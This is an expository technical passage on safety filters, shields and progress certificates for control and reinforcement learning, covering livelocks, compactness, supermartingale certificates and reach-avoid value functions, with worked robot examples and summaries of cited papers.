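A safety filter is the continuous counterpart of a shield. It replaces an unsafe action with a nearby or backup action that is safe. Many filters rely on a control barrier function, which Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, define for systems whose state *x* changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the control input. The safe states are those with *h*(*x*) ≥ 0. The function *h* is a control barrier function if every safe state has some input *u* for which

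∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) + α(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which *h* changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. So *h* can fall quickly while the system is far from danger, must fall more slowly as the system gets closer, and cannot fall at all on the boundary. The filter keeps the proposed input if it satisfies the inequality and otherwise substitutes the closest input that does, which makes it a form of action projection.

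Consider a point robot that sets its own velocity. It starts at (−3, 0) and its goal is at (3, 0), but a disc of radius 1 around the origin is in the way. The robot's controller proposes a velocity equal to the goal's position minus its own, so it heads straight for the goal. Let *h* = *x*² + *y*² − 1 and α(*h*) = *h*. At (−*p*, 0), the filter then limits the speed towards the disc to (*p*² − 1)/(2*p*):

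| Position | Proposed speed | Filtered speed |
|---|---|---|
| (−3, 0) | 6 | 1.33 |
| (−2, 0) | 5 | 0.75 |
| (−1.5, 0) | 4.5 | 0.42 |
| (−1.1, 0) | 4.1 | 0.095 |
| (−1, 0) | 4 | 0 |

Along this path *h* equals 8e^(−*t*) after *t* seconds. After ten seconds the robot is less than 0.0002 from the disc, and it keeps slowing down and never touches the disc.

At (−1, 0), the filter would accept any velocity with no rightward component, including straight up, so the robot could safely go around the disc. The livelock occurs because the filter chooses the acceptable velocity closest to the proposed one. The proposed velocity is (4, 0), so the filter chooses zero.

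### Rest points that repel and rest points that attract

A small displacement ends this particular livelock. Near the disc, the filter removes only the part of the velocity that points inwards, so a robot slightly above the axis slides upwards and over the top. A robot that touches the disc 0.001 radians from the rest point reaches the top in about 2.5 seconds.

Whether a rest point attracts or repels the robot depends on the shape of the obstacle. A robot on the boundary slides in whichever direction brings it closer to its goal. A rest point that is closer to the goal than the boundary points on either side therefore attracts the robot, and one that is farther away repels it. On the disc, (−1, 0) is the farthest point from the goal, so it repels the robot.

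If a block with rounded corners replaces the disc and its flat front runs from (−1, −2) to (−1, 2), the point (−1, 0) becomes the closest point on the front to the goal. A robot that arrives anywhere along this front slides to the middle and stays there. Random disturbances may not free it. If gusts never push a robot resting there up or down faster than 1 unit per second, it stays within 1 unit of the middle, because at that distance the controller pulls it back just as fast. A curved front also traps the robot if its radius of curvature at (−1, 0) is greater than the distance to the goal, which is 4 here.

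Mestres and colleagues prove that if the controller would always reach the goal without the filter, every rest point other than the goal lies on the boundary of the safe set. For the point robot, these are the places where the proposed velocity points straight into the obstacle.

In the plane, a single bounded obstacle creates an odd number *k* of these points if each is either stable or a saddle, which attracts along some directions and repels along others. Of the *k* points, (*k* + 1)/2 are saddles and (*k* − 1)/2 are stable. The disc has one saddle (*k* = 1), and the block has a stable point on its front and a saddle at each front corner (*k* = 3).

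At least one rest point is unavoidable in this setting. Some starting positions lead the robot over the obstacle and others lead it underneath. If the controller is continuous, a dividing line must separate the two groups, and a robot that starts on that line goes neither way. A single saddle is fairly harmless in practice because the robot is unlikely to start exactly on the line, but with a stable point, the robot gets stuck from a whole region of starting positions.

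Stable rest points can also occur without awkwardly shaped obstacles. Mestres and colleagues give one example with a convex safe set and another in which a stable rest point exists whatever stabilising controller the designer chooses. In a third, every point of a line segment is a rest point for any linear stabilising controller.

A filter can also keep the system moving without ever letting it reach the goal. In one three-dimensional example, the unfiltered system would spiral into the goal, but the filtered one can circle forever on the surface of a spherical obstacle. Mestres and colleagues prove that a steep enough linear α prevents such cycles in two dimensions. The state can also move away without limit. For any linear system with fewer inputs than state variables, there is a safe set in which every safe controller lets this happen from some starting points.

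### Removing the rest points

Changing α to let the robot approach the obstacle faster doesn't prevent stalling, because neither α nor the choice of *h* for a given safe set affects where the rest points are. *Characterization of the Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Planar Systems* (2024) had already shown, for a narrower class of systems, that α doesn't affect whether rest points exist.

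Some designs also require the filter to reduce a control Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from its goal. Combining the two requirements can even create rest points in the interior of the safe set, away from any obstacle. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, modified the optimisation problem to eliminate all of these interior points. Their method also removes rest points on the boundary where the input has no influence on *h*. The point (−1, 0) isn't one of these, because the input can move the robot directly away from the disc there.

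Reis and Aguiar (2024), in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*, show that the stability of a rest point depends on the geometry of both functions. They call a pair of functions compatible if it creates no stable rest point other than the goal, and they propose a way to avoid other stable rest points.

The block shows why the choice of distance measure matters. Instead of heading straight for the goal, let the robot move downhill on

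(*x* − 3)² + *y*² + 1.2(*x* − 3)*y*

This function still has its only minimum at the goal, but along the line *x* = −1 it is lowest at *y* = 2.4, which is above the end of the block's front. A robot that meets the front now slides up past the corner and continues to the goal. If the block also extends no further right than *x* = 1, the only remaining rest point is a saddle at the lower front corner. This adjustment depends on knowing the obstacle's size, because a taller block would trap the robot again.

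Mestres and colleagues also prove that the filter never interferes if the controller already stays inside the safe set while approaching the goal. For the point robot, a circular arena centred on the goal would qualify. But a controller that is already safe doesn't need a filter, so the result mostly helps when the designer can choose the safe set.

### Backup controllers that only know how to stop

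A barrier function may be difficult to find for a complicated robot. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) uses simulation instead. The method needs a backup policy, such as braking to a halt. A state is recoverable if a simulation shows that the backup policy would bring the robot safely to rest within *N* steps.

At each step, the shield simulates the learned policy's proposed action. If the next state is recoverable, the robot takes the action; otherwise, it follows the backup policy. The robot therefore moves only between recoverable states, all of which are safe.

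Unlike the fallback controller used earlier to enforce a deadline, a backup policy that only brakes does not steer toward the goal, so it can undo progress each time it takes over. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) describes robots that had to get through openings in rotating circular walls to reach a goal in the centre. Whenever the robot approached an opening, the backup policy could push it back outside. In many cases, training made this worse because the learned policy headed more directly for the goal and triggered the backup policy more often.

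Their alternative, Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding, keeps the same test for recoverable states but replaces the backup action with the first step of a short plan. From state *s*₀, a planner looks for actions *a*₀, …, *a*ₙ that maximise

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹*r*ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ*Q*(*s*ₙ, *a*ₙ)

Every state in the plan must be recoverable. Here *r*ᵢ is the reward at step *i*, γ is the discount factor, and *Q* is the learned estimate of long-term reward, which lets the planner account for a goal beyond its horizon. If the planner finds no such plan, the robot falls back on the ordinary backup policy. The learned policy also trains on the planner's actions, so it can learn to steer around an obstacle without the planner's help.

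Banerjee and colleagues compared the two methods on 13 tasks, with five random seeds for each and a planning horizon of five steps. These are the results for the four tasks with moving obstacles in which the agent controlled its acceleration directly:

| Task | Shield calls per episode, original | Shield calls, dynamic | Return, original | Return, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
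| One rotating wall | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two rotating walls | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Two thick rotating walls | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |

The original shield worked with a single wall, but in the hardest task most of its agents still couldn't get past the first wall at the end of training. Three methods that only discouraged violations did worse, and their agents learned to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles.

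The paper reports averages of 124.1 and 24.7 shield calls across all the tasks with moving obstacles, but the individual results it lists average 90.4 and 21.3. The second pair matches its headline claim of 76% fewer calls, though the improvement is large with either pair.

The accompanying theorem bounds recovery regret, the long-term reward the agent loses when the shield overrides it. As the planner's search effort grows, this regret falls to the order of γⁿ with probability one, where n is the planning horizon. If the learned *Q* is within ε of the true optimum, the proof bounds the regret by 2εγⁿ. With γ = 0.99, a horizon of five steps lowers that bound by only about 5%, so the accuracy of *Q* matters much more. In the experiments, a horizon of one step didn't work, while horizons of five and nine eventually performed equally well.

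A shield can have low recovery regret even if the robot never reaches its goal. Recovery regret compares a single action with the best one, assuming optimal behaviour from the next step on. Suppose the robot's only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and the best route takes *k* more steps. Standing still for one step reduces the value from γᵏ to γᵏ⁺¹, a loss of at most 0.01 when γ = 0.99. A shield that made the robot stand still forever would therefore have a recovery regret of at most 0.01.

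The method also requires a perfect deterministic model, and planning took 0.4 seconds per step on average when the shield intervened. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) drops the requirement for a known model. Its shield learns the dynamics from data and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, but it still needs a backup controller and a region that the robot never leaves under that controller. The learned policy acts only if the backup controller could return the robot to that region with high enough probability.

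Their theorem bounds the total risk of a safety violation by adding up the risks permitted at each step. Over 1,000 steps, a total risk of 1% allows an average risk of 1 in 100,000 per step. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot reaches a goal, and a backup controller that holds the robot in its safe region forever would satisfy the bound.

### Steps that shrink

Requiring the robot to get closer to its goal at every step is enough in a finite world, because there are only finitely many distances to go through. In a continuous world, the robot can get closer at every step and still never reach the goal.

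Suppose the goal is 1 metre away and the robot takes steps of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 metre and so on. Each step brings it closer, but all the steps together cover only

1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2

The robot never gets past the halfway point. The point robot approaching the disc behaves similarly. Its speed is always positive but falls so fast that it never travels more than 2 units.

A minimum step solves the problem. If every step covers at least 0.01 metres, the robot arrives within 100 steps. A weaker rule requires each step to cover at least 10% of the remaining distance. The robot then gets within a centimetre of the goal in at most 44 steps, but it may never reach the exact point, so the designer would have to count a small area around the goal as success.

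### When arrival implies a deadline

With finitely many actions and outcomes, any mask that surely enforces a goal does so within some fixed number of steps *N*, by König's lemma. This can fail with continuous actions. Suppose the robot must travel 1 metre and chooses a constant speed *v*, above 0 and at most 1 metre per step. It always arrives, but it takes about 1/*v* steps, so no single *N* is large enough for every choice of *v*.

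The finite bound returns under conditions that mathematicians group under the heading of compactness. Assume that some action is always admissible and that:

- All actions lie within a bounded range, and the admissible ones form a closed set, which means that a limit of admissible actions is also admissible. This must hold even when the state changes slightly along with the action.
- The next state depends continuously on the current state and the action.
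- The goal set is open, so that every goal state has a small neighbourhood of other goal states.

If every admissible run from a given start reaches the goal, then there is a number *N* such that all of them reach it within *N* steps.

To prove this, suppose there were no such *N*. Then the start would have admissible histories of every length that avoid the goal. An infinite sequence in a closed and bounded set always has a subsequence that approaches a limit in the set, so some of the first actions in these histories approach an admissible action *a*. Let *t* be the state that *a* leads to.

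For any length *m*, there are states arbitrarily close to *t* with goal-avoiding histories of length *m*. Some of those histories converge to an admissible history from *t*. This limit also avoids the goal, because the goal set is open and histories close enough to the limit would enter the goal if it did. So *t* also has goal-avoiding histories of every length, and the argument can start again from *t*. Repeating it forever produces an infinite run that never reaches the goal, which contradicts the assumption.

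The robot that picks a speed above zero violates the first condition, since its possible speeds approach zero but don't include it. Adding zero to the set allows the robot to stand still, so it is no longer guaranteed to arrive. Setting a minimum speed of 0.01 makes the set closed and guarantees that the robot arrives within 100 steps.

Even if every state's set of actions is closed, there may be no limit on how long a run takes to reach the goal. Suppose the robot may choose a speed of zero, but the mask then makes it jump straight to the goal at the next step. Every state has a closed set of actions and every run arrives, but runs can still take arbitrarily long because the mask treats a speed of zero completely differently from a speed just above it.

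Whether the goal is open matters for a similar reason. Suppose the robot first picks a position between 0 and 1, and its position then doubles at each step until it reaches 1. If the goal consists of exactly the points 0 and 1, every run reaches it, but the number of steps has no upper bound because the robot can start arbitrarily close to 0. If every position below 0.01 or above 0.99 counts as the goal, seven doublings are always enough.

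The result also holds under any disturbances within a closed and bounded range, as long as their effect is continuous. It establishes a deadline only for a mask that already forces arrival. A barrier filter's mask doesn't force arrival, because it allows the robot to stand still.

Requiring a minimum amount of progress at each step can cause a deadlock instead. Suppose the point robot moves in steps of up to 0.1, and each step must reduce its straight-line distance to the goal by at least 0.01. At (−1, 0), every such step leads into the disc, so no action is admissible. If the designer measures the distance along the shortest route around the disc, the robot can always make the required progress. That route is about 6.34 units long from (−3, 0), so the robot arrives within 634 steps.

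## Certificates that the goal will be reached

The point robot is guaranteed to arrive because every admissible step reduces the length of the shortest remaining route around the disc by at least a minimum amount. A progress certificate is any function of the state that decreases in this way. It is closely related to the Lyapunov function, which control engineers use to prove that a system settles.

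### Admitting only actions that make progress

Let *V* assign a non-negative number to every state, and let ε be a fixed positive amount. Outside the goal, the mask admits an action only if every possible next state *s*′ satisfies

*V*(*s*′) ≤ *V*(*s*) − ε

If *V* starts at 10 and ε = 0.5, then *V* is at most 10 − 0.5*n* after *n* steps. It reaches zero after 20 steps at the latest, and another step would have to make it negative, which is impossible. The robot therefore reaches the goal within 20 steps, whichever admissible actions the policy chooses.

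This mask needs no memory, because the current value of *V* limits the number of steps left, but it allows no pauses or detours. A looser mask allows any action that keeps *V* at or below the schedule 10 − 0.5*n*, so a robot that is ahead of schedule can pause or take detours until it is no longer ahead. The deadline mask with a fallback controller works the same way, with the fallback's remaining steps in place of *V*/ε.

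Both masks assume that every state outside the goal has an action that lowers *V* by ε. If *V* is 3 and the available actions lead to states with 2.8 and 3.1, the strict mask allows neither and the robot is deadlocked. Letting it take the better action may only produce a livelock, because the best action from the 2.8 state may lead back to 3. The designer therefore has to prove that a suitable action exists in every state the robot can reach.

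Without this proof, *V* can still be useful if the software predicts next states reliably. The mask checks the decrease only for the current state, and the robot either reaches the goal in time or gets to a state with no admissible action. An unproven *V* can therefore cause a deadlock but not a livelock. A deadlock happens at a definite step, so an operator can intervene then.

### Progress on average

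If the robot's wheels can slip, no useful function falls on every possible outcome. *V* can still fall on average. Probability theory uses the name supermartingale for a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, use one to prove that a policy reaches a target without first entering an unsafe region, with probability at least *p*. Their reach-avoid supermartingale is a continuous function *V* that meets four conditions:

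1. *V* is at least 0 everywhere.
2. *V* is at most 1 in every initial state.
3. *V* is at least 1/(1 − *p*) in every unsafe state.
4. For some fixed ε > 0, each step lowers the expected value of *V* by at least ε from any state outside the target where *V* is at most 1/(1 − *p*).

To see why this works, suppose each run stops when it enters the target or when *V* reaches 1/(1 − *p*). Until then, the expected value of *V* falls by ε per step. Since *V* starts at 1 or less and can't fall below zero, the run stops with probability one, after at most 1/ε steps on average. If *p* = 0.9, the upper limit is 10. The average of *V* never rises above its starting value, so at most 10% of runs can reach that limit, and at least 90% must stop at the target.

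Suppose a robot stands on a pier, 2 metres from the dock and 4 metres from the open end. Each step takes it 1 metre towards the dock with probability 3/4 and 1 metre back with probability 1/4. Let *V* = 2ᵏ/4, where *k* is the distance to the dock in metres. *V* is 1 at the start and 16 at the open end, and each step multiplies it by 7/8 on average. This certifies a success probability of at least 1 − 1/16, or 93.75%, and a mean of at most 16 steps. The true figures are 98.9% and 3.9 steps, so the certificate is valid but loose. Subtracting the lowest value of *V* and rescaling improves the probability bound to 95.2%. Žikelić and colleagues make the same adjustment after training.

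The certificate depends on the transition probabilities, unlike a shield that depends only on which transitions are possible. If wind raises the chance of a step back from 1/4 to 1/3, this *V* stops falling on average and no longer proves that the goal will be reached.

Žikelić and colleagues certify a single policy, but their proof uses the policy only in the fourth condition. A mask can therefore allow every action that lowers the expected value of *V* by ε, and any policy restricted to these actions has the same guarantee. The certified policy's action is always one of them, so the mask allows at least one action at every step until the run stops.

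### Training a certificate and then checking it

Finding *V* by hand is hard for most systems, so Žikelić and colleagues train one neural network as the policy and another as *V*. Their algorithm alternates between a learner and a verifier:

1. **Pre-train the policy.** The reward is 1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe region.
2. **Train *V*.** The loss function penalises violations of the conditions at a finite set of states. It also penalises networks whose outputs change too steeply.
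3. **Check *V* everywhere.** The verifier covers the state space with a grid and tests the conditions with rigorous bounds on the networks' outputs.
4. **Add the failures to the training states.** The learner then retrains both networks, and the verifier uses a finer grid. This continues until *V* passes or time runs out.

The third step has to cover infinitely many states with finitely many tests. It relies on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If every state is within distance τ of a grid point, the verifier requires *V* to fall by more than τ*K* on average at each relevant grid point, where

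*K* = *L*_V · (*L*_f · (*L*_π + 1) + 1)

The constants *L*_V, *L*_f and *L*_π belong to *V*, the system's dynamics and the policy, respectively. Moving from a grid point to a nearby state changes the current value of *V* by at most τ*L*_V and its expected next value by at most τ*L*_V*L*_f(*L*_π + 1). These bounds add up to τ*K*, so *V* must fall at the nearby state too.

The benchmarks were a linear system with limited controls, an inverted pendulum and a task with two obstacles. The comparison method first learned a certificate for reaching the target without regard to safety, and then derived a safety probability from it. The highest success probabilities that each method could certify within three hours were:

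| Task | Comparison method | Reach-avoid supermartingale |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | failed | 90.4% |

All three tasks have only two state variables. In the first two, the agent also starts within 0.1 of the target in each coordinate, so only the collision task requires it to travel far.

In a second experiment, the policies received 20 rounds of pre-training instead of 100. With the policy fixed, the algorithm found no certificate for any task. When it could also change the policy, it certified 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. The algorithm returns "unknown" when it finds no certificate, so these failures don't prove that the policies were bad.

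### Values that mark where success is possible

A learner can also estimate the states from which success is possible. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) replaces the usual sum of rewards with a margin of success. A function *l* is at most zero inside the target, and a function *g* is positive when the system has failed. A run's score at each step is the larger of the current *l* and the highest *g* so far, and its final score is the lowest of its step scores.

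Suppose *l* takes the values 3, 1 and −1 over three steps, while *g* takes −2, −0.5 and −2. The final score is −0.5, so the run succeeded with a margin of 0.5, set by *g* at the second step. If the robot had hit an obstacle at that step, raising *g* to 0.2, the score would be 0.2, a failure. If the score were a sum of rewards instead, the reward for arriving could offset the collision.

The value *V*(*s*) is the lowest score that any sequence of controls can achieve from *s*. The robot can reach the target safely exactly when *V*(*s*) ≤ 0. For a system without chance, *V* satisfies

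*V*(*s*) = max{*g*(*s*), min{*l*(*s*), min *V*(*s*′)}}

where the inner minimum is over the available actions. This equation alone can't distinguish progress from a livelock. Let *l* be −1 at the Dock and 1 elsewhere, and let *g* be −1 everywhere except Crash. In the Cellar, where the only action is to wait, the equation becomes *V* = max{−1, min{1, *V*}}. Every number from −1 to 1 satisfies it. The solution −1 would wrongly mark the Cellar as a place from which the robot can reach the Dock.

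Hsu and colleagues fix this with a discount factor γ below 1. They multiply the right-hand side by γ and add (1 − γ) · max{*l*(*s*), *g*(*s*)}. In the Cellar, the only solution is now *V* = 1, which correctly indicates failure. They also prove that the discounted equation always has a unique solution, and that Q-learning on a finite grid converges to it under standard conditions.

The discounted solution underestimates the set of states from which success is possible. With these values of *l* and *g*, a state *n* steps from the Dock has *V* = 1 − 2γⁿ, which is negative up to 6 steps away for γ = 0.9 and up to 68 steps away for γ = 0.99. Hsu and colleagues prove that the region where *V* is negative never includes a state from which success is impossible, and that it approaches the true region as γ approaches 1, under mild conditions.

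A mask that only keeps *V* at or below zero keeps the goal reachable but doesn't ensure that the robot reaches it, since the robot can still wait in the Yard. The exact discounted value allows a stronger mask. If *V*(*s*) is negative outside the target, some action leads to a state with *V*(*s*′) ≤ *V*(*s*)/γ. This is because *l* is positive outside the target, so the added term in the equation is positive and the discounted term must be below *V*(*s*). A mask that admits only such actions always allows at least one, and each step multiplies the distance of *V* below zero by at least 1/γ. Since *V* is never lower than *g*, the robot must reach the target in finitely many steps if *g* has a lower bound. It also never fails on the way, because *g* stays negative.

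### Why a learned value isn't a proof

Computing *V* on a grid is practical only for systems with up to about five continuous state variables, according to Hsu and colleagues. They therefore also approximated it with a deep Q-network and measured how often its predictions disagreed with what the learned policy achieved:

| System | State variables | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
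| Car with tight turns | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car with wide turns | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
| Two cars, attack and defence | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

The dangerous error is a false success, where the network predicts that the policy will reach the target safely but the policy fails to do so. The theorem about underestimating the region applies only to the exact solution, so it doesn't rule out these errors.

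To fix this, they simulate the learned policy from the current state. An accurate simulator rules out false successes, even if the policy is poor. For the cars, false failures remained, at rates of 4.8% and 2.5%. A shield can then use the learned policy as its backup, as in model predictive shielding. Unlike a backup that only brakes, this one always gives the robot a working route to the target. The robot may still never arrive if the policy being shielded never takes that route.

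One successful simulation doesn't guarantee success against an opponent who may behave differently. In the game with two cars, Hsu and colleagues took states from which the attacker succeeded in simulation and tried up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of moves for the defender in each round of testing. In 33% of these states, at least one sequence stopped the attacker.

In *Guaranteed Reach-Avoid for Black-Box Systems through Narrow Gaps via Neural Network Reachability*, Chung, Jung and colleagues (2024) address robots that lack reliable equations of motion. They train a network on recorded trajectories, then compute which starting positions and manoeuvres bring its predicted path to the goal. To allow for prediction errors, they shrink the goal and enlarge the obstacles by the largest errors found in sampling. The method worked on a model car that drifted into a parking space and on a boat in strong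 disturbances. However, the guarantee assumes that no future error exceeds the sampled maximum. Even after 1,000 independent samples, the next one has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the maximum for a given error.

### Staying at the goal and returning to it

A robot may reach a target but be unable to stay there. Suppose the target is a zone 2 metres long. A robot enters it at 3 metres per step and can slow down by 1 metre per step at each step. It travels another 2 + 1 = 3 metres before it stops, so it leaves the zone.

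Chenevert, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems*, solve this in two stages. They first learn which part of the target the robot can stay in forever, despite any disturbance within a given bound. They then learn how to reach that part safely, and switch to the policy for staying once the robot is inside. If training were free of error, this would identify every state from which the task is possible. With training error, they report an accuracy above 95%, which is again measured rather than proven.

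The Dock duty instead requires returning to the goal set infinitely often, so a certificate must allow *V* to rise after each visit. Outside the goal set, the expected value of *V* must fall by at least ε per step. At a goal state, it may rise by at most a fixed amount *M*. After each visit, *V* can therefore fall by only a finite amount before another visit, which occurs with probability one.

Suppose the robot's *go* works half the time. Let *V* be 0 at the Dock and 2 in the Yard. Trying to leave the Yard lowers the expected value of *V* from 2 to 1, and *return* raises it from 0 to 2, so these values satisfy the conditions with ε = 1 and *M* = 2. A mask based on these values blocks *wait* because it leaves *V* unchanged.

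*Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) gives the first certificate of this kind for all omega-regular objectives. The certificate proves that a property holds with probability one.

*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) handles probabilities below one with two functions. It combines the system with an automaton for the specification, which turns the specification into a Büchi objective. The safety function shows that the system probably stays inside a region forever. The liveness function shows that the system keeps visiting the accepting states as long as it stays in that region. Both functions must work for the same choices of the controller and the automaton, because proofs about different behaviour would not together guarantee that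 the specification is met.

Their main example is a random walk that starts between 2 and 3 and must visit zero or below infinitely often. Each step is uniform between −2 and 1, but the walk freezes if it ever passes 100. No certificate for probability one can exist, because the walk may freeze. For the safety function, take the position minus 100. It starts at η = −97 or lower, falls by ε = 0.5 per step on average, and its change at each step lies in an interval of length *M* = 3. The probability of staying below 100 forever is then at least

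1 − exp(8ηε/*M*²) = 1 − exp(−43.1)

so the risk is at most about 2 in 10¹⁹. For the liveness function, take the position plus 2, or zero if that is negative. At positive positions it falls by 0.5 on average, and elsewhere it rises by at most 1.

Both projects search for certificates automatically by assuming that the functions are polynomials and solving for their coefficients. Henzinger and colleagues tested their prototype on random walks, which are far simpler than most learned controllers. A failed search does not show whether the property is false or the polynomials were too simple. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) addresses completeness, the theoretical question of whether a certificate exists whenever the property holds.

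Another 2026 paper, *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, connects certificates with the quantities that reinforcement learning already estimates. The simplest such quantity is the expected number of steps to the goal. If it is finite, it falls by exactly 1 per step on average, so it is a certificate with ε = 1. A network's estimate of it is still a certificate if the error is at most δ in every state, with δ below 1/2, because the errors before and after a step can cancel at most 2δ of the decrease. A low average error on test states isn't enough, because the robot could get trapped in a single region where the error is large.

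### Choosing among certified controllers

A designer can let the learner choose among controllers that are each known to work, instead of checking a learned controller. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated quadcopter that has to settle into a hover. Each action selects a set of gains, which determine how strongly the controller reacts to errors in position, speed and so on. The learner never sets the thrust or torque directly.

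Tsai and colleagues prove that, with a fixed set of gains, the quadcopter's tracking error shrinks until it is within a limit that depends on how abruptly the reference path changes. They conclude that the quadcopter stays in one safe set however the learner switches between gains. But the proof uses a different Lyapunov function for each set of gains, and the quadcopter may leave a region under one controller that it would never leave under another.

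Two controllers that each work perfectly can fail together. Suppose a system has two errors, *x* and *y*:

- Controller A changes (*x*, *y*) to (2*y*, 0).
- Controller B changes (*x*, *y*) to (0, 2*x*).

Either one removes any error within two steps. But if a learner starts at (1, 0) and alternates between them, beginning with B, the errors are

(1, 0) → (0, 2) → (4, 0) → (0, 8) → …

Controller A always lowers *V*_A = |*x*| + 3|*y*|, and controller B always lowers *V*_B = 3|*x*| + |*y*|, until the errors are zero. The first step of this run lowers *V*_B from 3 to 2 but raises *V*_A from 1 to 6, so A then starts from a worse position.

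If every controller lowered the same function by enough, any sequence of choices would converge. Otherwise, a mask can use one controller's function to restrict the others. With *V*_A, the mask always allows controller A, but it can allow B only when |*x*| is less than three fifths of |*y*|, because B does not lower *V*_A elsewhere. The learner still has some choice, and the errors can no longer grow without limit.

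The designer can also make the learner keep each controller for a minimum time. If a switch multiplies the relevant function by at most 10 and every step then reduces it by 10%, 22 steps more than offset the switch. Tsai and colleagues impose a minimum time, mainly to prevent excessive switching, but they don't derive it from such a bound.

They tested four ways of choosing gains, with 40 simulated flights for each:

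| Choice of gains | Average reward | Average number of switches |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | −1,873 | 27 |
| 10% random choices | −1,914 | 206 |
| 30% random choices | −2,143 | 515 |
| Entirely random | −2,353 | 987 |

No flight ended unsafely, although each lasted 1,000 time steps and the random policy switched at almost every step. This suggests that these particular gains are compatible, but 40 safe flights show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate under that policy is below about 7%. A search for a shared Lyapunov function could determine whether the gains are compatible in the linear error model.

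### What it costs to check more dimensions

The quadcopter has 14 state variables, while the benchmarks for neural certificates have two. The difference is mostly due to the type of controller. Tsai and colleagues' control law cancels the quadcopter's nonlinear behaviour, so the remaining errors follow a linear equation, and standard matrix calculations can determine whether each set of gains makes the system stable. The cancellation is exact only if the quadcopter model is exact.

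For a neural policy, the verifier of Žikelić and colleagues has to cover the state space with a grid. If *V* falls by at least 0.01 per step and *K* = 10, τ must be below 0.001. With each variable ranging over an interval of length 2, a regular grid then needs about 4 million points in two dimensions and about 5 × 10²² in six. At a billion points per second, the six-dimensional check would take around 1.5 million years. The training penalises steep networks because smoother ones lower *K* and so allow a coarser grid. Halving *K* cuts the number of points by a factor of 4 in two dimensions and 64 in six.

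Simulation, as in the shield of Hsu and colleagues, avoids the grid by checking only the robot's current state. The computation it needs depends mainly on the length of the simulated run, and Hsu and colleagues used it with six state variables. But it has to be repeated while the robot operates, and it gives no assurance about states the robot hasn't reached yet.

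## Unbounded action sets and language-model agents

In a continuous world, a mask that forces arrival also sets a deadline if the actions form a closed and bounded set. The whole numbers are unbounded, so a mask can force arrival without setting a deadline when the robot chooses among them. Suppose the robot must choose a whole number *n* each time it returns to the Yard, and the mask then makes it wait exactly *n* steps before going to the Dock. The robot always reaches the Dock, but no *N* limits the wait before it chooses, because it could choose *N* + 1. König's lemma doesn't apply because the first choice has infinitely many branches.

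This mask allows every finite wait but excludes waiting forever, because each wait must begin with a number that eventually runs out. No mask over finitely many actions can do this. The movements it allows are therefore exactly those that fulfil the Dock duty.

The drawback is that the robot has to name a number in advance, and it can't know which one to name if it is waiting for a parcel that arrives with probability 0.1 at each step. The mask can fix this by letting the robot lower its number at any time but never raise it. A robot that names 100 and leaves as soon as a parcel arrives makes an empty trip about 0.003% of the time.

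Real robots have finite memory, so there is always some bound. A 32-bit counter stops at 4,294,967,295, which is a 136-year wait at one step per second.

### Rankings beyond the natural numbers

A progress certificate with whole-number values can't prove that this robot arrives. After naming *n*, the robot needs *n* + 1 more steps. The certificate must fall by at least 1 per step, so its value at that point must be at least *n* + 1. Since *n* can be any whole number, the certificate's value before the robot names *n* would have to exceed every whole number.

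Mathematicians extend the whole numbers with ordinals. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. What matters for a proof is that every strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite. The robot's rank can therefore be ω before it names a number, *n* + 1 just afterwards and 0 at the Dock. If it names 5, the ranks are

ω → 6 → 5 → 4 → 3 → 2 → 1 → 0

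If the robot may replace its number once with another, possibly much larger, the rank can be a pair of numbers, the revisions left and then the steps left, compared in dictionary order. Going from (1, 3) to (0, 1,000,000) is a decrease because the first entry falls. If the robot may also choose at the start how many revisions it will have, the proof needs the ordinal ω², which is larger than all these pairs.

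Requiring a function to decrease only on average doesn't always avoid the problem. If the robot draws *n* with probability 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)) for each *n* ≥ 1, it still arrives on every run, but its mean wait is infinite. No non-negative real-valued function can fall by a fixed amount per step on average, since that would imply a finite mean wait.

Infinite branching can also make the usual algorithm miss states. Suppose an operator announces how many steps the gate in front of the Dock will stay shut, and the number has no upper limit. The algorithm builds the set of states from which the robot is certain to get through, round by round, and adds a state with *n* steps left after roughly *n* rounds. It can add the state before the announcement only after all of these, so it never does, even though the robot is certain to get through from there. To find that state, an algorithm has to reason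 about all values of *n* at once, using formulas instead of lists of states.

### Turning numbers into a finite game

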